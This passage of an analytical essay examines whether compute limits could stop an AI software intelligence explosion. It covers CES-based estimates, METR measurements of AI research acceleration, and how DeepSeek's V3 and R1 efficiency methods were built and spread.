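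A bigger problem is that researchers' compute was growing too, so whether past software progress implies an explosion or a slowdown depends on how much of it came from compute. Suppose, to use round numbers, that efficiency quadrupled every year while the number of researchers doubled. If the added researchers account for all of the progress, *r* is 2 and progress accelerates. Now suppose that experiment compute also quadrupled every year and mattered as much as labour. Research effort then grew by √(2 × 4), or 2.8-fold, a year, and *r* is only 1.33. With the number of chips fixed, effort would also grow only with the square root of labour, so *r* would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, and at 1.33 progress would slow down.

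### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often use this formula for how two inputs combine to produce something:

*Y* = (*a* · *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to AI research. *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at one half. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, both inputs are necessary, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress however much labour a developer adds.

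For example, if *K* is 1, ρ is −0.2 and *L* is 100 (a hundred times today's labour), then *L*^ρ is 0.398. The average of that and *K*^ρ, which is 1, is 0.699, and raising the average to the power of −5 gives about 6, so progress is only about six times as fast as today. As labour grows without limit, *L*^ρ approaches zero, the average approaches 0.5, and the pace approaches 0.5⁻⁵, or 32 times today's.

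| ρ | Pace with 10× labour | 100× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of model to argue that a software intelligence explosion might fizzle out. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, and used an example from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speedup of between about 2 and 100 times.

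Even a limit of 32 may be more restrictive than it looks. Near the limit, research effort stays roughly constant while improvements keep getting harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes twice as long as the last, so the explosion would slow down by itself.

### What four AI companies' spending shows

Evidence from factories may not apply to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers, using the responses of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to price changes between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can use chips in place of people should buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

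Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Either input can largely replace the other if σ is above 1, but a shortage of one holds back the other if σ is below 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, so a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute went with about a 2.6% rise in research compute per employee. An elasticity that high would mean labour can replace compute very well.

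Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that, as the largest models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs that a company could afford. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

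The results differ because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As raw compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if they were using it in place of people. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than salaries. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

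The data consist of only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, although the second estimate is supposed to be about how companies choose that number. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which shows how uncertain the ratio is. Using the wrong ratio does not matter here if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

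One statistical reason to doubt the first estimate is that accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result. If raw compute were the right thing to count, the result should not have changed. If the second estimate is closer to the truth, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They think that's fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

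### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would make compute a weaker bottleneck than most economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. If ρ were −0.4, even an unlimited number of researchers of current ability could not produce that speed-up.

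Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or focus on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for using existing models. Davidson thinks only one of these approaches has to work.

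Davidson also points out that research depends on experiments, which take less compute as software improves. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This is a good objection to treating *K* as fixed. It has less bearing on the estimate of *r*, because experiments also took less and less compute in the past, and the historical rate of software progress already includes that benefit.

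A sceptic could argue that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Better software then doesn't help, because it improves the experiments and the training runs equally. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of these large experiments the world could run has been falling for years, yet software progress hasn't slowed down. Epoch AI's growth rates, 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI chips and fivefold for the largest training runs, imply that this number falls by about a third a year. But the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year, so the number of large experiments it could run fell much more slowly. Davidson's reply is therefore weaker for the companies most likely to automate research first.

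Davidson's other main argument is that economists' estimates imply limits that are too low to believe. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress at least ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't reach 30 times. He bases this on thinking about what they could do and on conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept the lower limit.

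The value of ρ makes little difference at first within the range of −0.2 to 0. With 100 times as much labour, progress is 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if it is 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, progress is 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. So if Davidson has the range right, a compute bottleneck probably wouldn't prevent the early part of an explosion, but it could end the explosion before it went very far.

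Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho's best guess is that software progress currently multiplies effective compute by 10 each year. At that rate, the increase would take five years, so progress would have to average five times today's pace. If the current rate is instead 3 times a year, the rate in several older studies, progress would have to average more than ten times today's pace. Under the manufacturing figure, a fivefold speedup is only just possible, and a speedup of more than tenfold is not.

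Training time is another obstacle. Eth and Davidson note that each new generation of AI could take months to train, and suggest that more efficient methods would shorten the runs. A developer that needs only a third of the compute for some capability can train the model in a third of the time on the same chips. A developer that uses the gain this way can't also use it to make that model more capable.

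### Small experiments and scarce data

Much of this dispute depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models and trust the results on large ones. The history of the transformer suggests that they sometimes can't. If the number of chips stopped growing, training runs would soon stop getting larger, and developers would lose the gains that depend on scale. But researchers would then only have to predict what works at a size they already know well, rather than at ten times the size of today's runs.

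A company could test much of this directly by giving similar teams the same AI systems but different amounts of experiment compute, then trying the methods they found in full-size training runs. The results would be much stronger evidence about ρ than salaries and the rental price of chips are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* at least proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to guess.

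Data could become a bottleneck even if experiments don't. AI systems can write huge numbers of mathematics problems and programming tasks, but this uses the same chips that run the experiments and the automated researchers.

The hardest data to get may be evidence about which long-term decisions were good. A computer can check a program in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was worth choosing, and adding AI researchers does not shorten that wait. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, this delay makes reinforcement learning harder to apply to such decisions. Fully automated research would need AI that makes them well.

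### How close AI is to doing the research

METR tracks progress by measuring each model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

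The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

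Models do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measurements from inside the companies also show shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents at OpenAI, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex programming tasks that involved inference code. The Rundown AI found in the company's figures that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed some human intervention.

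Ramez Naam, who made the complexity argument against explosive self-improvement, thinks these figures undermine the most aggressive forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. But if horizons for work inside the companies also doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 33-fold in about a year and a half, so the gap would amount to a fairly short delay. Naam argues that they don't follow this trend, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October.

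OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

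### Evidence from Anthropic

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They also had more compute, so the increase doesn't show how much the AI agents helped. Evidence from Anthropic has a similar problem, but it is more informative about overall progress.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models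 About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be narrow. A separate Epoch AI study of AI progress found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

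Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, wasn't involved in the assessment but estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows at the same rate as before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and software previously improved tenfold a year, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

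She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that ρ is 0. Under these assumptions, labour must increase by the square of the factor by which software progress increases, which gives 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers are also using up the easy improvements sooner. This means each researcher does in a day what would otherwise take ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

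The agreement is only weak evidence about ρ. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast while compute stays on its old path, labour has to increase about 6-fold if ρ is 0, 8-fold if it is −0.2 and 14-fold if it is −0.5. Staff members' impressions aren't precise enough to distinguish these values, yet progress could accelerate without limit if ρ is 0 and could reach at most four times its old pace if ρ is −0.5. The speed-up is evidence against a very strong bottleneck, because if ρ were −1, unlimited labour could only have doubled the pace of software progress.

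After METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed and an explosion is moderately more likely, but he changed his view of the compute bottleneck only slightly. He argues that roughly doubling the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck, but he had always found a bottleneck that appears somewhat later more plausible.

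That argument assumes that only labour accelerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to increase experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. AI assistance would then account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether experiment compute accelerated, since a company can increase experiment compute without growing its final training runs any faster.

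If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's guess suggests. Davidson's inference would also be weaker, because extra compute would have helped make the extra labour productive.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing, and nobody has yet observed a leading developer automate its research with a fixed supply. If Anthropic's training compute had stopped growing and software had kept improving 2.7 times as fast as before, overall progress would still have been about 1.6 times its old rate. The evidence doesn't show whether software could have kept improving that fast without growing experiment compute.

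A bottleneck might stop AI progress from accelerating indefinitely but still leave it very fast. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

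## DeepSeek V3 and R1 and the spread of their efficiency methods

US export controls have left Chinese developers with something close to a fixed supply of chips, a limit no leading American developer has had to work under. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on V3, a month later. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier, and probably took about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek also published both models' weights and explained how it made them, so other developers could copy its methods.

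### The chips DeepSeek could buy

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government extended the rules to the H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory and reads it faster.

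In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with companies like OpenAI. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of the estimated 50,000.

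### The training compute and the quoted cost

V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, the main phase of training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time as 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Some commentators suspected the company of hiding a larger run. Epoch AI calculated from the reported hours that the chips would have run at about 23% of their rated speed, and concluded that the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

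Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which may be slightly too high. In early 2025, Epoch AI had guessed that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, but DeepSeek later disclosed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000. V3's main training phase took about 18 times as many chip-hours, so R1's total was probably nearer 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

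The figure for o1 is much less certain. OpenAI has not disclosed it, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP speculative. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took relatively little compute. The true ratio between the two models' training compute could easily be several times larger or smaller than ten.

Some of the compute saving is expected from a later model. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and did almost as well on a set of tests that SemiAnalysis combined into one score (94.1 against 95.5). If software becomes 10 times more efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, seven months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.8. DeepSeek seems to have cut it by more than that, unless the estimate for GPT-4o is too high. But OpenAI also had those seven months to improve its methods, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still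 about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

Price is a poor guide to efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

Newspapers widely quoted a training cost of about $6 million for V3. DeepSeek calculated its figure, $5.576 million, by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used for all of V3's training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company wrote in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data collection and the price of the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and that one of its methods, latent attention, took a team several months to develop. The $294,000 figure for R1 also excludes trials on a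 smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

Developing V3 cost far more than $5.6 million. That figure is closer to what another company would pay for the computing to train a similar model using DeepSeek's published methods, though the company would also need skilled engineers and some experiments of its own. Who can build such a model depends more on the cost of reproducing V3 than on the cost of developing it.

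### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, on any one token. Most of the weights belong to experts, small networks that sit side by side within a layer. Of V3's 61 layers, 58 each have 256 experts, plus another expert that processes every token.

A router compares the token's current representation with a list of numbers for each of the 256 experts, gives each expert a score between 0 and 1, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. Training adjusts the experts and the router together, and this determines which kinds of token each expert handles, without anyone designing the experts as specialists.

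*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) compares the compute used to train V3 with that of ordinary models, which use every weight on every token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 405 billion weights, takes 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as much.

A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the other experts idle and those experts poorly trained. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the experts' scores directly. After every training step, it lowers the scores of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises those of underused ones by the same amount. These adjustments affect only which experts the router chooses, not how much each chosen expert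 contributes.

The experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to eight experts and back in nearly every layer. Epoch AI estimated that, if all this traffic went over the network between servers, sending tokens to their experts once in each layer would take over 11 days of the run. Training needs several such exchanges, which together could easily have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. DeepSeek was able to train the model despite the H800's slow links, but working around them took some arithmetic capacity and a lot of engineering.

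This design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert might be needed for the next token. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. It can still run on cheap hardware, though slowly. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer GPU, produced nearly 20 tokens a second.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that fills a chip's memory during long conversations. A transformer's attention step has many parallel parts, called heads. For each token, the model stores a key and a value in every head. It uses the key to calculate whether the token is relevant to later tokens, and the value is the information passed to them if it is.

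V3 has 128 heads in each layer, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would therefore store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 values per token per layer

DeepSeek's version first squeezes the token's representation into a list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads. It stores that list, along with 64 numbers that record the token's position:

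512 + 64 = 576 values per token per layer

V3's cache is about 57 times smaller than it would be with ordinary attention. Using the sizes in the V3 report, the model stores 576 values in each of 61 layers at two bytes each, or 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues give for the whole model. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, the cache takes up 9 gigabytes. With ordinary attention it would take up 512 gigabytes, more than the memory of six H100s.

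The factor of 57 exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, because its rivals had already stopped using ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the largest Llama 3.1 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. They store 4.7 and 7.3 times as much per token as V3, partly because they have more layers. In each layer, they store 2,048 values per token, 3.6 times as many as V3.

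Working from compressed keys and values takes extra arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile because chips generating text usually have arithmetic capacity to spare, and compression reduces how much data they have to move. That reduction came from a change in the model's design, which is relevant to Dettmers's argument that moving data will hold AI back.

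Dettmers might reply that nobody can make the same saving twice, but DeepSeek has since made another large one. Its V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, stores only about 890 bytes per token, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). V3 stores 79 times as much.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. But 8-bit numbers are very coarse. The format DeepSeek used can represent numbers from 1 to 2 only in steps of an eighth (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), and it can't represent very large or very small numbers.

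Engineers normally rescale a whole table of numbers so that its largest entry just fits. If one entry is far larger than the others, many of the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek divided its tables into small groups, such as 128 neighbouring values, and rescaled each group separately, so an unusually large number reduced the precision only of values in its own group.

The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of the running total when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision.

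DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, about what chance variation between runs would produce. The V3 report claims the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues say that leading American companies had already been training this way for some time. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a method was already in use before it was published.

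### GRPO

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much each update can change the model.

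Suppose the model writes 16 answers, each earning a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a much stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason DeepSeek needed a strong base model.

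The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains another large network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and compute that network would need.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without giving it any examples of reasoning to imitate. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules rewarded answers for being correct and for following the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took a little over eight days on 512 H800 GPUs.

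R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added rounds of training for writing and general helpfulness.

### How the methods spread

DeepSeek described GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and latent attention in May 2024, with its earlier model V2. Neither method attracted much notice outside the field until R1 came out. By February 2025, two papers had described ways to convert other developers' models to latent attention, one of them meant to work "in Any Transformer-based LLMs". *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites both.

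GRPO spread just as quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), published two months after R1, used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on four Nvidia A40s, a cheaper and older chip. The researchers adapted open-r1, a public reproduction of R1's training that the company Hugging Face had already started. In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described R1's training process as the de facto reference for teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning.

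Large developers copied the architecture too. According to the timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3. Kimi K2 has V3's basic design, including latent attention, but with 384 experts in a layer instead of 256 and half as many attention heads. In February 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5, which uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek had introduced in September 2025. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In sparse attention, a small component that needs little compute picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the full attention step is applied only to those.

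The methods spread most obviously through published papers. DeepSeek described them in enough detail for others to rebuild them, down to the size of each layer. Others could also check the papers against the released model. Epoch AI, for example, could confirm which parts of V3 held its parameters from a configuration file that came with the weights.

Methods also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. This probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek hired only within China, so it did not recruit people from OpenAI.

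A company that keeps its methods secret still reveals which problems are worth working on when it releases a model. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but several companies had reasoning models within months. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure prediction program, within seven months of its release.

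Reasoning may have been unusually easy to copy. Patel and colleagues point out that it was a new approach in which a little compute still brought large gains. They expected copying to take longer as developers scaled the approach up.

### How much developers gain from secret methods

If methods spread so easily, different companies should get similar results from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

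ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where *y* is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures whatever a company does consistently better than others, and the remainder covers differences between individual models.

Dividing an effect by *β* converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The estimate of *β* was 0.789, and the effect for the latest period, compared with the earliest, was 0.692. Shared progress was therefore worth

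10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute

The two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is a factor of about 3.4 per year, close to the older estimates of software progress.

The differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results. The developer effect also includes better data and training on the outputs of stronger models, so Microsoft had not necessarily discovered a better algorithm. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same company, with the least efficient tenth needing at least 41 times as much compute as the most efficient tenth.

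Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. This seems low for a company known for efficiency, possibly because the main equation assumes a company is equally efficient at every size, although Microsoft mostly made small models and V3 was very large. When they looked only at large models from major developers, their coefficients implied that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta, though still less efficient than OpenAI. The study excludes reasoning models, including R1.

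Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. They estimate that training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Methods mattered more for less capable models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The study's exact numbers for frontier models are doubtful. It puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on a website's estimate. This is likely much too high, since it is 40 times the 10²⁶ FLOP mark that the largest runs have probably passed. The comparison also starts from Llama 2, although GPT-4, which used far more compute, was already available. Both choices make the growth in compute look larger. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and still found that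 compute was the main driver, so that finding is more reliable than the percentages.

R1 fits this picture better than it seems to, because DeepSeek used a tenth of the compute to match a level OpenAI had already reached and did not surpass it.

### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete with them at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

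A method narrows the gap between a smaller company and a larger one only if it helps the smaller company more. If DeepSeek publishes a way to train models with half the compute, OpenAI can use it too and still has ten times as much effective compute. Patel and colleagues expected American companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements "almost immediately". Gains that grow with scale, like the transformer's, help the larger company more.

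Copying also takes time. Even if a company understood a rival's new method on the day it was released, it might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. In practice, the company also has to run experiments to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Zhipu have still had to pay for these despite copying.

A small company could instead try to invent better methods than its larger rivals. Having little compute may encourage it to gamble on unusual designs, and DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO are good examples. But larger companies can test more ideas and pay higher salaries, and most of the biggest advances, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Distillation is the one method that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours followers, because they can learn from a stronger model that someone else paid for. It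 might narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning could change the result. The gap could also widen if leading companies use their larger supply of chips to run more AI systems that do AI research.

DeepSeek's actions since R1 support the argument that better methods don't fully replace chips, because the company still appears to have sought out the most advanced ones. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found signs that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100 and also subject to export controls, for the V4 models it released in 2026. Training starts from random-looking numbers that depend on the hardware that generates them, and traces of these numbers remain in the finished weights.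 In six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards, the traces match Blackwell chips, while those in earlier models from the same companies match the H100's generation. This shows which chips generated the starting values but doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, though it would be strange to use them for only the first step.

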